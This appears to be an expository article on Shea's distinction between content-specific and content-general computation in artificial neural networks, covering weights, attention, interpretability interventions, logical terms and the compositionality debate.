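# Content-specific computation in artificial neural networks

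## Representations, units and computations in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computing system that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such networks label photographs, translate between languages and power chatbots. They can work by "content-specific computation", in which a step from one internal state to another is right only because of what those states represent. For example, a network may go from detecting certain textures in a picture to labelling it "dog". The philosopher Nicholas Shea introduced the idea in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021) and contrasted it with computation that works for any subject matter, such as the steps of logic.

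Two questions motivate the idea of content-specific computation. The first is what in a network carries meaning. A network contains only numbers, so anyone who claims that it represents dogs has to explain which numbers represent them. The second is what makes a step from one meaningful state to the next correct. When a network goes from representing fur to representing "dog" rather than "train", we need to explain both why the step happens and why it is correct.

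### Units, layers and weights

A neural network is made of units, or artificial neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit's activity at any moment is a single number. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activities it receives from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through an activation function. This function might squeeze the sum into a fixed range or replace it with zero when it falls below a threshold.

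For example, a layer might have two units, A and B, whose inputs are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Unit A has a weight of +1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right one, and B has the reverse. The activation function leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative sums to 0. If the left pixel is at 0.9 and the right at 0.2, A's sum is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and B's is −0.7, so the activities are 0.7 and 0. If the left pixel is at 0.3 and the right at 0.8, the activities are 0 and 0.5. If the pixels are equally bright, both activities are 0.

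The activities of all the units in a layer form an activation pattern. The example has two units, so its pattern is a point in a two-dimensional space, while a layer of a thousand units has a pattern in a thousand-dimensional space. The pattern in the example separates three cases: brightness that falls from left to right, brightness that rises, and brightness that stays the same. Neither unit can separate all three alone, since A is zero both when brightness rises and when it stays the same.

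All the units in a network calculate much the same simple function, so what the network can do depends mainly on its weights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains. In any sizeable network, the weights are learned in training rather than set by hand. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, example by example, towards values that give better outputs. Suppose an output unit should have an activity of 1 whenever brightness falls from left to right, and its weight from A is 0.5. On the first pair of pixels, A's activity is 0.7, so the output unit's activity is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which is 0.65 too low. A standard rule changes the weight by the error times the activity of the sending unit times a small constant. With a constant of 0.1, the change is 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.046, which raises the output from 0.35 to 0.38. For weights in earlier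 layers, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how changing each weight would affect the final error. A language model learns in the same way, but its task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text.

Once training stops, the weights hold whatever the network has learnt, because the wiring was the same at the start and the activities change with every new input. Shea points out that a basic network therefore keeps no separate record of the pictures it was trained on. Its memory of them is its disposition to respond to new pictures in certain ways, so memory and computation are the same thing. Because the same weights are used for every input, an adjustment that improves the response to cherries can spoil the response to trains.

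### Attention

Most current language models are transformers, which add an operation called attention that the two-unit layer lacks. The model turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and revises that vector from layer to layer based on the surrounding text, largely through attention. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the model has to connect "it" with "class".

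The model computes three more vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file, and the value like the contents of the file. To compare the query of "it" with the key of "class", the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a high score when the vectors point the same way. It then scales the scores and converts them into positive attention weights that sum to 1. Suppose the scaled scores are 3 for "class", 1 for "student" and 0 for "chose", and ignore the other words. The usual conversion, softmax, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so "class" gets a weight of about 0.84, "student" 0.11 and "chose" 0.04. The output for "it" is the sum of the three values in those proportions, so the operation in effect copies the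 value of "class", whose key best matched the query, with a little of the other two mixed in.

A transformer runs many of these operations in parallel, in components called attention heads. Each head adds its result to the residual stream, a running vector at the token's position. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare the stream to an addressable memory, which some heads write to and others read from. The learnt weights that produce queries and keys stay fixed after training, but the model computes the attention weights anew for each text, so the route information takes depends on the input.

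### Representation, content and vehicle

This arithmetic can be described without reference to meaning. To account for meaning, philosophers speak of representations, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes as internal components whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. A representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical or mathematical item that carries the content, such as a unit, a direction in the space of activation patterns, or a whole pattern. The content is what the representation is about. In the pixel example, the vehicle would be the pattern (0.7, 0), and the content would be that brightness falls from left to right.

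The distinction is easy to lose because machine-learning researchers use the word "feature" both for a direction in activation space and for the property that the direction supposedly represents, such as being a curve or being the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues point out that this conflates research into what contents a model has learnt to represent (for example, the states of its users, or only facts about word order) with research into which vehicles carry a given content.

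According to Millière and Buckner, naturalistic theories of content have converged on two conditions for a pattern to have content. The pattern must reliably carry information about something, and the system must use that information in its further processing. It must also be possible for the pattern to misrepresent. If both flies and bees trigger a state in a frog's brain, and the state stands for whatever triggers it, then it means "fly or bee" and the frog is never wrong. The usual solution is to appeal to the state's function and say that it represents what evolution, or training in a network, selected it to track. The frog is then wrong when a bee triggers the state.

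According to the representational theory of mind, which Shea (2024) builds on in *Concepts at the Interface*, thinking is a causal process over vehicles, arranged so that it respects their contents. The theory offers an explanation of why a machine can behave as if the contents of its vehicles mattered, even though the vehicles don't affect each other by virtue of what they stand for. Charles Babbage's difference engine is an early example. The positions of its wheels stand for numbers, and Babbage designed the wheels to push each other so that their final positions stand for the correct results.

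Shea calls a transition (a step from one or more representations to another) faithful to content when correct inputs make its output correct, or likely to be correct. A step from a circle's diameter to its circumference is faithful if the output stands for π times the input. Much of perception is faithful only in the weaker sense that its outputs are likely to be correct. For example, the visual system moves from patterns of contrast to the edges of objects, which works in ordinary surroundings but presumably can fail when there is a sharp shadow. Shea's theory also allows for steps that go wrong systematically, as when someone who has adapted to prism goggles takes them off. Enough steps must be faithful for content to explain what the system does, but Shea does not say how many, and his purposes don't require him to.

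A classical computer program and a trained network can both meet this standard, but in different ways. In the classical picture, thinking resembles a program that applies rules to structured symbols. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) traces this picture to the early days of cognitive science. The programmer writes the rules, the data sit in a separate memory, and anyone can change one entry without changing the rest. A trained network has no such list of rules. Its designers choose the wiring and the training task, and training finds the weights, which dispose the network to turn one pattern into another. This contrast describes typical cases. Trained networks can acquire operations that look much like rules, and experiments are needed to determine how far they do so.

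### Levels of description

Neural networks run on classical computers, so a single event in a network has several true descriptions: current flows through silicon, a processor multiplies and adds, units sum their inputs, and a pattern that represents a contrast is followed by one that represents an edge.

Shea's claim about content-specific computation concerns transitions between activation patterns. This is his response to a common objection, that computation can't depend on subject matter if every unit does the same arithmetic on every input. He agrees that common principles hold throughout at the level of units and at every level below it. He chooses the level of activation patterns because it connects with the task. Training shaped the network to map some regions of the input space to one output and other regions to another, and an explanation of how it does so cites the patterns in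 between. If the pixel layer received a temperature and a humidity instead of two brightnesses, the units would compute the same sums, but the step to "brightness falls from left to right" would no longer be faithful to anything.

Williams and colleagues argue that mechanisms nest inside mechanisms and that no level is privileged, so which level to study depends on what a researcher wants to explain, predict or control. That seems right, and it means that Shea's claim is not undermined by its choice of level. But the claim that a network computes in a content-specific way is incomplete unless it specifies the level.

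### Ablation and patching

To find out which states carry which contents, researchers often start by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

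Evidence of use comes from interventions. An intervention changes an internal state and measures what happens downstream. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, express its result as an indirect effect:

m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x)

Here x is the input, V is the component under study, and m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular answer. V takes the value v when left alone, and "do" indicates that the experimenter has set V to v′.

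Ablation removes a state from a model. After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should favour "are" over "is", which requires it to detect that the subject is plural. Millière and Buckner report that Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and that this impaired its subject-verb agreement. This is good evidence that the model had been using that information.

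In the pixel example, setting unit A to zero changes the pattern from (0.7, 0) to (0, 0), which is the pattern for even grey. The ablation therefore makes the layer represent its input falsely instead of representing nothing. Researchers may instead set the unit to an average value or to its value on some other input. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the choice of replacement value among several choices, often left implicit, that the outcome depends on.

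Patching replaces part of a network's state with the corresponding part from another run. Millière and Buckner give an example with three runs. The model first completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the experimenter saves its activations. It then completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The third run repeats the Germany prompt, but one component receives its saved value from the France run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carries information on which the answer depends. The component may be a whole layer, an attention head or a single unit. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that many versions of the method assume that the basic carriers of information are subspaces (sets of directions in activation space) rather than individual units.

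Ablation and patching can give different results for the same component without either being wrong. If any one of several components can produce an effect on its own, removing just one makes no difference. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a result of this kind for an idealised model, in which patching any single carrier flips a decision but removing any single carrier does not. Patching can mislead by activating a dormant pathway that plays no part in the network's normal operation, a problem that *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* credits Makelov and colleagues with identifying. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining the methods, patching in unrelated states as a control, and checking that the effect holds on fresh examples.

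An experimenter can intervene on one unit, a combination of units, or a full activation vector. Mueller and colleagues weigh these options, and the choice bears on an old dispute over whether single units have fixed meanings. That dispute is about the vehicles of representation, whereas Shea's distinction is about the transitions between representations. Olah and colleagues found that in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, single units that respond to fur feed into single units that respond to dog heads. Shea cites this finding but notes that many computations probably run over distributed patterns. If the same contents were spread across a thousand units, the step from fur to dog head would be just as closely tied to dogs. Conversely, a system that measures the distance between any two stored patterns does the same thing whatever the patterns stand for, even if no unit in it means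 anything by itself. Finding the vehicle of "fur" therefore doesn't show whether the step is content-specific. To find out, one would have to change the subject matter and see whether the same machinery still gives the right answers.

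## What makes a computation content-specific

To tell whether a network's machinery still gives the right answers when the subject matter changes, we need a standard for right answers. Shea's standard is faithfulness to content, and it comes in different strengths. The strongest is that of deductive logic, as in the textbook inference:

All humans are mortal.
Socrates is human.
So Socrates is mortal.

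A valid deduction from true premises always has a true conclusion. Shea gives an example of weaker faithfulness, in which a thinker goes from "p is more than 95 per cent probable" to "p", where p could be any statement, such as "the train will be on time". If the probabilities are accurate, this thinker will be wrong less than one time in twenty. But if someone draws 14 independent conclusions that are each 95 per cent probable, the chance that all of them are true is only about 49 per cent (0.95 to the power of 14).

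A step can be faithful even if its starting point is false. Someone who believes that all humans are immortal and concludes that Socrates is immortal has taken a faithful step to a false conclusion.

Whether a step is content-specific depends on which contents its faithfulness relies on, not on how strong that faithfulness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* (2005) gives the example "If Socrates is orange, then he is colored", which is necessarily true but which most people wouldn't call a truth of logic. The step from "orange" to "colored" can't go wrong, but only because of what those two words mean. By contrast, the step from "95 per cent probable" to plain assertion works just as well for the weather as for trains, even though it sometimes goes wrong.

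### The definitions of 2021 and 2024

In his 2021 article, Shea defines a step as content-specific when it is faithful "only because of the specific contents represented" by its input and output. His example is a network that labels pictures. The step from a certain region of input patterns to the output "train" is likely to be right because patterns in that region tend to come from pictures of trains and the output stands for the label "train". Shea calls all other faithful steps, such as measuring the distance between two activation patterns, "non-content-specific".

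His rule of thumb is that when steps are content-specific, knowing the right response to one input is almost no help in finding the right response to another. Knowing which patterns should lead to "train" doesn't help you find the ones that should lead to "cherry". By contrast, anyone who can reason from "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" also knows what to do with "All meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat".

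The 2021 wording leaves a gap, because the Socrates inference also relies on some of its input content, namely the meaning of "all". Shea closes the gap in the 2024 book by calling a transition content-specific if its faithfulness "depends on the content of representations other than broadly-logical terms", and content-general if it "depends at most on the content of broadly-logical terms". A broadly-logical term is one whose meaning underpins some generally applicable pattern of inference. Shea's examples are "all", "and", "if … then", "% probable" and "observed". He contrasts them with terms such as "Socrates" and "mortal", which belong to an open class that a language can always add to. The words "at most" cover steps that rely on no logical term, such as the trivial step from p to p.

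Shea also changed his mind about mathematics. In 2021 he grouped mathematical functions with logical ones as non-content-specific, citing, among other examples, the algebraic step from (x − 1)² ≡ x² − 2x + 1 to 2x ≡ x² + 1 − (x − 1)². In the book, he treats arithmetic as content-specific to some extent. Children can roughly add, subtract and multiply the sizes of large arrays of objects, probably using brain signals that track number. Shea points out that such signals are useful for many tasks, but that combining them gives correct results only because they represent quantities. Adding a signal for the smell of coffee to one for the smell of rain wouldn't give a correct result. He regards the mathematical operations built into ordinary computers as somewhat content-specific for the same reason.

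The same ambiguity is familiar from the philosophy of logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arithmetic seems to have no particular topic, since anything can be counted, but it also seems to be about numbers.

Shea's solution is to make the distinction a matter of degree. The wider the range of representations a step can operate on while remaining faithful, the more content-general it is. Logic is at the general end of the scale, arithmetic is fairly close to it, and the step from pixels to "train" is far from it. The book still uses the algebra example to show that content-general steps can run on variables. This is consistent only if "content-general" includes steps near the general end, since x has to stand for a number or something that behaves like one. A network that has learnt modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, raises the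 same issue.

A system might also move along the scale. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea replies to commentators by imagining a perceptual system that tracks several visible relations, such as bumping, hitting and throwing. By discarding detail, the system could come to represent the broader relation of causing something by visible contact, and by discarding more, causation in general. Computations on "x causes y" would then work for far more subjects than computations on "x bumps y", though they still wouldn't work for some relations, such as "x is older than y".

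### Changing the subject matter

The 2024 definition suggests a test in which we keep the machinery and the broadly-logical terms, replace everything else the representations are about, and check whether correct inputs still make the output correct or likely to be correct.

The Socrates inference is content-general because it remains valid when its terms are replaced. Replacing "human" with "teapot", "mortal" with "blue" and "Socrates" with "this" gives "All teapots are blue, this is a teapot, so this is blue". The premise about teapots is false, but if it were true, the conclusion would be too.

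A thinker might also go straight from "Moby is a whale" to "Moby is a mammal", without using a general premise about whales. This step works equally well for any other whale, but the test requires varying the predicates as well as the name. Replacing "mammal" with "carpenter" would give a step from "Moby is a whale" to "Moby is a carpenter". If both predicates can vary, the only pattern left is "x is F, so x is G", which is unreliable. The original step is content-specific because it is faithful in virtue of what "whale" and "mammal" mean.

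Suppose the image classifier's weights received numbers from a microphone instead of a camera. A pattern that fell in the "train" region would no longer indicate that a train was in view, and the output would be right only by luck. The steps to "train" and "cherry" are therefore content-specific, even if the network applies them very regularly. Many image networks, for example, use the same weights at every position in the picture (called convolution), so they respond to an edge in the top left corner just as they would to one in the middle. Convolution makes a step general across positions, much as the whale inference is general across names. Shea notes that this doesn't make the networks' steps content-general, since a network may still treat one pattern of edges quite differently from another.

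The last case is navigation. An animal's brain contains place cells, each of which is active when the animal is at a particular location, and cells for nearby locations tend to be active together. This is an example of a cognitive map. To plan a route, the brain can activate chains of these cells while the animal stays still, and pick the shortest chain. Suppose one chain runs from the pub to the square to the library, and another from the pub to the park to the bridge to the school to the library. If every link represents about the same distance, the first chain represents the shorter route because it has two links instead of four. Shea calls this an elegant mechanism, but says it is faithful only because the cells represent locations and their joint activity represents closeness in space. If the cells represented people and their joint activity represented family resemblance, the brain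 would pick the same chain, but the chain would not represent a route.

Whether the map's computation is content-specific depends on what its output represents. If the output were only "two links connect these items", the same mechanism would give correct results for resemblance, friendship and many other relations. Shea accepts that a map can support more general inferences like this, including some that depend only on its representing a relation between two things. So researchers have to settle what a network's outputs represent before applying the test, and two who settle this differently could classify the same arithmetic differently.

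### Material inference

The step from "Moby is a whale" to "Moby is a mammal" resembles what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called a material inference, such as inferring from the fact that it is raining that the streets will be wet. Sellars held that this is a kind of inference in its own right, not a logical argument with a premise left out. The inference about the streets is good because of facts about rain and streets.

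Sellars was writing about language. Shea keeps the idea that an inference can be good because of its subject matter, but applies it to any step between representations, whether or not they are words. The whale step is closest to Sellars's examples because it links two thoughts that anyone could put into sentences. The step from edges to shapes in an image classifier links representations that aren't sentences, but it too is likely to be right because of facts about its subject. Shea's version also doesn't require accepting that a word's meaning consists in its use.

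Material inferences don't have to be true by definition either. A content-specific step can rest on an ordinary fact, such as that dogs bark. Philosophers once hoped to find a privileged set of material inferences, called meaning postulates, that would be necessarily true and would help to define each concept. According to Shea, most theorists have given this up because they couldn't identify such a set. A thinker can also revise a content-specific step. For example, students who first meet the symbol ∞ reason with it as if it were a natural number, then learn to use it more carefully after running into contradictions.

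### Logical terms have content too

One objection is that logical inferences are content-specific too. The Socrates inference fails if we change "all" to "some", because Socrates might not be among the humans who are mortal. The logician George Boolos, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said that logic can easily be regarded as being about negation, conjunction, identity and the notions that "all" and "some" express. If so, logic has a subject matter, as other fields do.

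Shea agrees that valid inferences depend on the contents of their logical terms, but his 2024 definition sets those contents aside. A term counts as broadly logical, and is therefore exempt, if it supports a pattern of inference that works across subjects, so the exemption isn't an arbitrary list. "All" qualifies because it supports inferences about whales, prices and prime numbers, whereas "whale" only supports inferences about whales.

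Shea also has a bolder reply, which depends on a theory of how logical terms get their content. On Christopher Peacocke's account, "and" means what it does because of inferences such as the one from "p and q" to "p". If so, the inference's faithfulness depends only on content that its form fixes. "Socrates", by contrast, gets its meaning from the thinker's relation to a particular man. Shea's definition doesn't need this theory to be true.

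He does make a prediction that psychologists could test. If the two kinds of step differ, people should detect a logical contradiction ("red and not red") differently from one that depends on the meanings of ordinary words ("red all over and blue all over").

### Which terms are logical?

Logicians agree that "not", "and", "or", "if", "all" and "some" are logical expressions and that "red" and "boy" are not. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about a vast range of cases in between, including identity, tense, "necessarily" and "there are infinitely many", and there is little consensus about what the distinction is based on. Shea's definition relies on a distinction of this kind, so it may seem open to the same dispute.

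The best-known criterion, which goes back to Alfred Tarski, is permutation invariance. As Bonnay explains in *Logicality and Invariance*, an operation is logical if swapping the objects it applies to never makes a difference. In a world that contains only Ann, Bob and Cath, "Someone is asleep" is true if at least one of them is asleep, and swapping the people doesn't change how many are asleep. So "someone" is logical. "Ann or Bob is asleep" is true if Ann is the only one asleep, but becomes false if we swap Ann with Cath, so an operation that singles out Ann and Bob is not logical.

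Two arguments support the criterion. One is that logic is the most general theory, so its notions should stay the same under the widest possible class of transformations. The other is that logic is formal and should not depend on which object is which.

"Most" also passes the test. If two of the three people are asleep, then most of them are, and after any swap two of the three are still asleep. Yet "most" can't be defined with the ordinary "all" and "some" of first-order logic. "There are uncountably many" also passes, although it seems to belong to set theory. *Isomorphism Invariance and Overgeneration* lists critics, from Christopher Peacocke to Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who argue that the criterion wrongly counts mathematical notions as logical. One of them, Bonnay, proposes a stricter test that requires logical operations to ignore more than the identity of objects.

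Shea replies that he doesn't need to settle this. Logicians study abstract structures, while he is interested in steps that occur in brains and computers, and an intermediate case is not a problem for his account of those. He places "most" at the broadly-logical end of the spectrum because it can support inferences on any topic. Some logicians have also moved towards treating logicality as a matter of degree. Kennedy and Väänänen (2021), in *Logicality and Model Classes*, relate the invariance criterion to other properties of logical systems and arrive at a graded concept of logicality.

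The reply seems sound, but Shea's category is looser than his comparison with permutation invariance might suggest. His list includes "observed", which is not permutation-invariant, since swapping an observed raven with an unobserved one changes which ravens have been observed. Shea also gives no way of measuring how wide a step's range is. Comparisons are safest where one range includes another. The Socrates pattern is more general than addition because it works for numbers and many other things. It is harder to say whether addition is more general than reasoning about causes.

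### Green and grue

"Observed" is on the list because of inductive inferences, which have the form "All observed Ks have been P, and a is a K, so a is P". The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this form can't be reliable for every predicate. Suppose "grue" applies to anything green that is examined before 2100, and to anything else that is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. By induction, an emerald first examined in 2101 will be green, but it will also be grue, which for that emerald means blue. The two inferences have true premises and the same form, but their conclusions conflict, so the reliability of an inductive inference must depend partly on its predicate.

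Deduction doesn't have this problem. If all emeralds are grue and this is an emerald, then it is grue.

Shea accepts that induction is somewhat less general than deduction, but notes that it works for very many ordinary predicates. This reply is reasonable only if content-specificity is a matter of degree. On a strict reading of the 2024 definition, induction would be content-specific, because its faithfulness depends on whether P means "green" or "grue", so the definition is better read as describing the two ends of a scale.

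A thinker who applies induction to "green" but never to "grue" may be combining a general rule with a content-specific sense of where to use it. Shea suggests, as one possible explanation, that people catch cheats in a similar way, by combining general reasoning with content-specific biases that draw their attention to situations in which someone takes a benefit without giving what is owed in return.

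### Hidden premises

Adding the premise "All whales are mammals" turns the whale inference into a deduction. A critic might say that content-specific steps are just general ones with an unstated premise.

For Shea, whether a computation is content-specific depends on whether the premise it relies on has a vehicle, meaning a state that represents it. One thinker might have a state that represents that whales are mammals, and could use it in other reasoning, such as concluding that an animal that isn't a mammal isn't a whale. Another might only be disposed to go from "whale" to "mammal". Computer programs can differ in the same way. One might look up the value of π in memory and multiply a circle's diameter by it. Another might have a step that multiplies whatever it receives by 3.14159. Both compute the circumference correctly, but only the first has a representation of π that other steps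 could read.

Shea cites an experiment by Lea, Mulligan and Walton that shows how one might find out which kind of step people are taking. Participants read about Nathan, a best man whose car breaks down on the day of the wedding. The text says that he can't give his speech unless he arrives before the meal, and that people were halfway through eating when he got back. Later, the groom's mother compliments him on his speech. Readers who have inferred that he gave no speech should slow down at this sentence. Participants did slow down if they had read the condition about the meal shortly before the news of his late return, but not if they had read it ten sentences earlier, unless a cue reminded them of it. This suggests that they needed the premise to be explicitly represented to draw the inference. By contrast, readers who learn that an angry husband threw a delicate vase against a wall will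 slow down if the vase is later intact, even if the text doesn't say that vases break.

The vase example shows that the text doesn't have to supply the premise, but readers may still quickly recall one from memory. Shea treats it as an open empirical question whether people step directly from one concept to another. He mentions a rival explanation of the whale inference, on which people explicitly represent that whales are a kind of mammal and apply a general rule to that premise. If they do, their step is content-general. Whether a step is content-specific therefore depends on how a particular system gets from one representation to another, and a step between the same two sentences can be content-specific in one system and content-general in another.

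Every system has to take some steps simply because of how it is built or trained, so the critic also can't object to content-specific steps merely on that ground. A thinker who has the premise "All whales are mammals" still has to get from that premise and a second one to a conclusion. If that step needed a further premise, so would the next one, and the thinker would never reach the conclusion.

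A basic neural network's memory consists of dispositions, so a hidden premise would have no vehicle. Shea accepts that an image classifier's weights store the information that inputs in a certain region are likely to be pictures of dogs, but the network can use this information only by entering the states that the disposition connects.

### How a step can draw on meaning

If vehicles do all the causing, it may seem odd to say that a step depends on meaning. When one thought causes another, it would still have done so if it had been false or about something else. No inner reader checks what "whale" refers to before going on to "mammal", and if one did, we would have to explain how that reader understands anything.

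A standard explanation of logical inference appeals to form. The thinker infers "Socrates is mortal" because the premises have the form "All Fs are G" and "x is F", and formal properties belong to the vehicles. As Shea points out, this explanation covers only the contents of the logical terms. Someone could make the Socrates inference correctly without any idea who Socrates was.

His explanation of content-specific steps is historical. For example, a child who has the concept of a dog learns that dogs bark. After using this knowledge often enough, the child goes from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" automatically. The child has this disposition because one concept refers to dogs, the other refers to barking, and dogs do bark. If all dogs stopped barking tomorrow, the child would still expect Fido to bark for a while, because the vehicles now carry out the disposition by themselves. The meaning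 explains how the child acquired the disposition and isn't an additional cause each time the child uses it. The same explanation seems to work for a classifier, whose weights lead from certain patterns to "train" because training pictures with those patterns showed trains and the people who labelled them knew what "train" meant.

Shea also describes a stronger view, on which the disposition to go from "dog" to "barks" is part of what makes the concept refer to dogs. This could make faithfulness too easy to achieve, if a step helps determine the contents by which we judge it. But the versions he discusses don't make every step faithful. On one version, only some uses of the disposition help fix the content, such as those that led to survival and reproduction. The historical explanation doesn't depend on this stronger view, and Shea doesn't claim that either view settles whether content has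 causal power of its own.

Shea admits that one consequence of his account looks paradoxical. Suppose someone has always treated birds as having beaks, without putting it into words, and now forms the explicit belief that all birds have beaks. She knows more than she did, but when she reasons logically from this belief, she draws less on the meaning of "bird" than when she relied on her old disposition. Shea thinks this is an advantage, because she still has the disposition and can now also take steps that don't depend on it. For example, even someone who has never seen a bird can conclude from "All birds have beaks" and "A hoopoe is a bird" that a hoopoe has a beak.

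## How the distinction differs from compositionality, variable binding and modularity

The inference about the hoopoe needs two thoughts that share a part, the concept of a bird. Whether neural networks can have thoughts with parts is an older dispute. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the networks of their day did not have such thoughts. They concluded that the mind is not a network of that kind, though one might be the hardware for a classical program.

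### Compositionality and systematic thought

A representation is compositional if its meaning depends on what its parts mean and how they are arranged. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer "A" from "A and B". The first writes P whenever a string of the form "P&Q" appears on its tape. The string "A&B" contains the symbol "A". The second is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". Only the label "A&B" has parts, and the network would run the same way with any other labels.

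Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument is about systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, as we would expect if both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. If each thought were a separate node, a mind could have one without the other. Similarly, someone who memorises a phrase book can know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. They accept that a designer could always add the missing node, but object that nothing in the architecture requires it, so the architecture doesn't explain why minds are systematic.

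Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same argument about inference. A network could infer "P" from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or could simplify only the premises it acquired on a certain day. People don't have gaps like these. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by saying that thoughts have parts and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged, so one operation handles every "and". The explanation needs both the structure and the processes that respond to it. They say that a theorist who accepts structured thoughts but lets them trigger each other only by association has "the can but not the opener", because no process in that theory uses the structure.

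Shea says that philosophers writing about networks have mostly discussed how representations are built, and that his distinction concerns how a system processes them. This describes the debate fairly, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were already making a claim about processing when they demanded structure-sensitive processes. Shea adds a way to classify processing without mentioning structure, so the type of processing and the structure of the representations can vary separately.

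### Smolensky's reply

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a pattern of activity can encode a structured thought without containing the thought's parts as separate pieces. His method assigns a vector to each item and each role, multiplies each item's vector by the vector for its role, and adds the products.

For example, let John be (1, 1) and the girl (1, −1), and let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one (0.8, −0.6). To make John the lover, we multiply each of John's numbers by each of the lover's, which gives (0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8). Doing the same for the girl as the loved one gives (0.8, −0.6, −0.8, 0.6). The sum of the two, (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, 1.4), represents that John loves the girl. If they trade roles, the sum is (1.4, 0.2, 0.2, −1.4).

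No single unit stands for John in either pattern, but a network can still recover the lover's identity. It splits the first pattern into pairs of numbers and takes the dot product of each pair with the vector for the lover role. The results, 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 and −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1, form John's vector, (1, 1).

Fodor objected that a part has to be physically present to cause anything, and the parts aren't physically present in these patterns. Smolensky doubted that a constituent means exactly the same thing in every context. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, cited the many attempts to give networks structured representations and concluded that structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement.

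Shea's distinction between content-general and content-specific computation doesn't depend on whether a network's representations are compositional. Suppose a network has a structured pattern for "John loves the girl". It could replace whatever fills the lover's role with "someone" to reach "Someone loves the girl". That conclusion follows whoever the lover is, and the same operation would work for hating or teaching. But training might also lead the network to go straight from the pattern to "John will buy flowers", which is likely to be right only because of what lovers tend to do. Both steps start from the same structured pattern, but only the first is content-general.

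General processing doesn't need much structure either. Shea notes that a stored record of a video-game screen can be a plain list of numbers with no recombinable parts, yet a program can compare it with any other record using the same procedure.

Shea does expect general-purpose structure and general processing to occur together. In a sentence, the same way of combining words can attach any property to any object, whereas in the brain's map of places, joint activity represents only closeness in space. The sentence's flexibility would be wasted on a system that reasoned only in content-specific ways. Heemskerk and Piccinini, in *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, reply that sentences and maps differ only in degree, with sentences putting fewer limits on what we can combine. On their view, the relation between "that orange" and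 "is round" mirrors the relation between the orange and its roundness, much as relations on a map mirror relations on the ground.

If they are right, Shea can't draw a sharp line between kinds of structure, but his distinction between kinds of processing was already a matter of degree. Shea also concedes that flexible thought might use only special-purpose structure, with a clever system of inferences making up for that limitation.

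### Variables, roles and fillers

Variable binding means temporarily assigning a value to a placeholder that a system can also compute with separately from that value. A program that calculates circumferences, for example, has a placeholder for the diameter and gives it a new value for each circle. Researchers have long regarded this ability as a key attribute of classical computers.

Variable binding is not the same as content-generality. The inference from "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" to "Socrates is mortal" is content-general but uses no variables. We may describe its pattern with the letters F and G, but the thinker only has to treat all thoughts of that form alike and doesn't have to store a formula with gaps in it. Conversely, a content-specific step can use variables. A mental system for catching cheats might store the rule "if x took the benefit and x didn't pay,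 blame x". Here x can stand for anyone, but the rule works only because of what benefits, payment and blame are.

Role-filler independence, a related idea, requires that an item keep its meaning whichever role it plays and that any item be able to fill any role. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a proposal that lacks this independence, in which "John as lover" and "John as loved one" are unrelated features. Having one of these features would then not help a system represent the other.

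Shea illustrates the independence of roles and fillers with a family tree of the Romanovs that has portraits instead of names. The lines stand for descent, and any portrait could go in any position. He contrasts it with the evolutionary tree that Charles Darwin sketched in a notebook in 1837, which has variables instead of particular people. The Romanov tree shows that roles and fillers can be independent without variables.

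Logical inference needs this independence, at least within a single argument. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower" means the same thing in both premises. Two different transitive relations wouldn't be enough. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about the speed of turtles relative to Ferraris.

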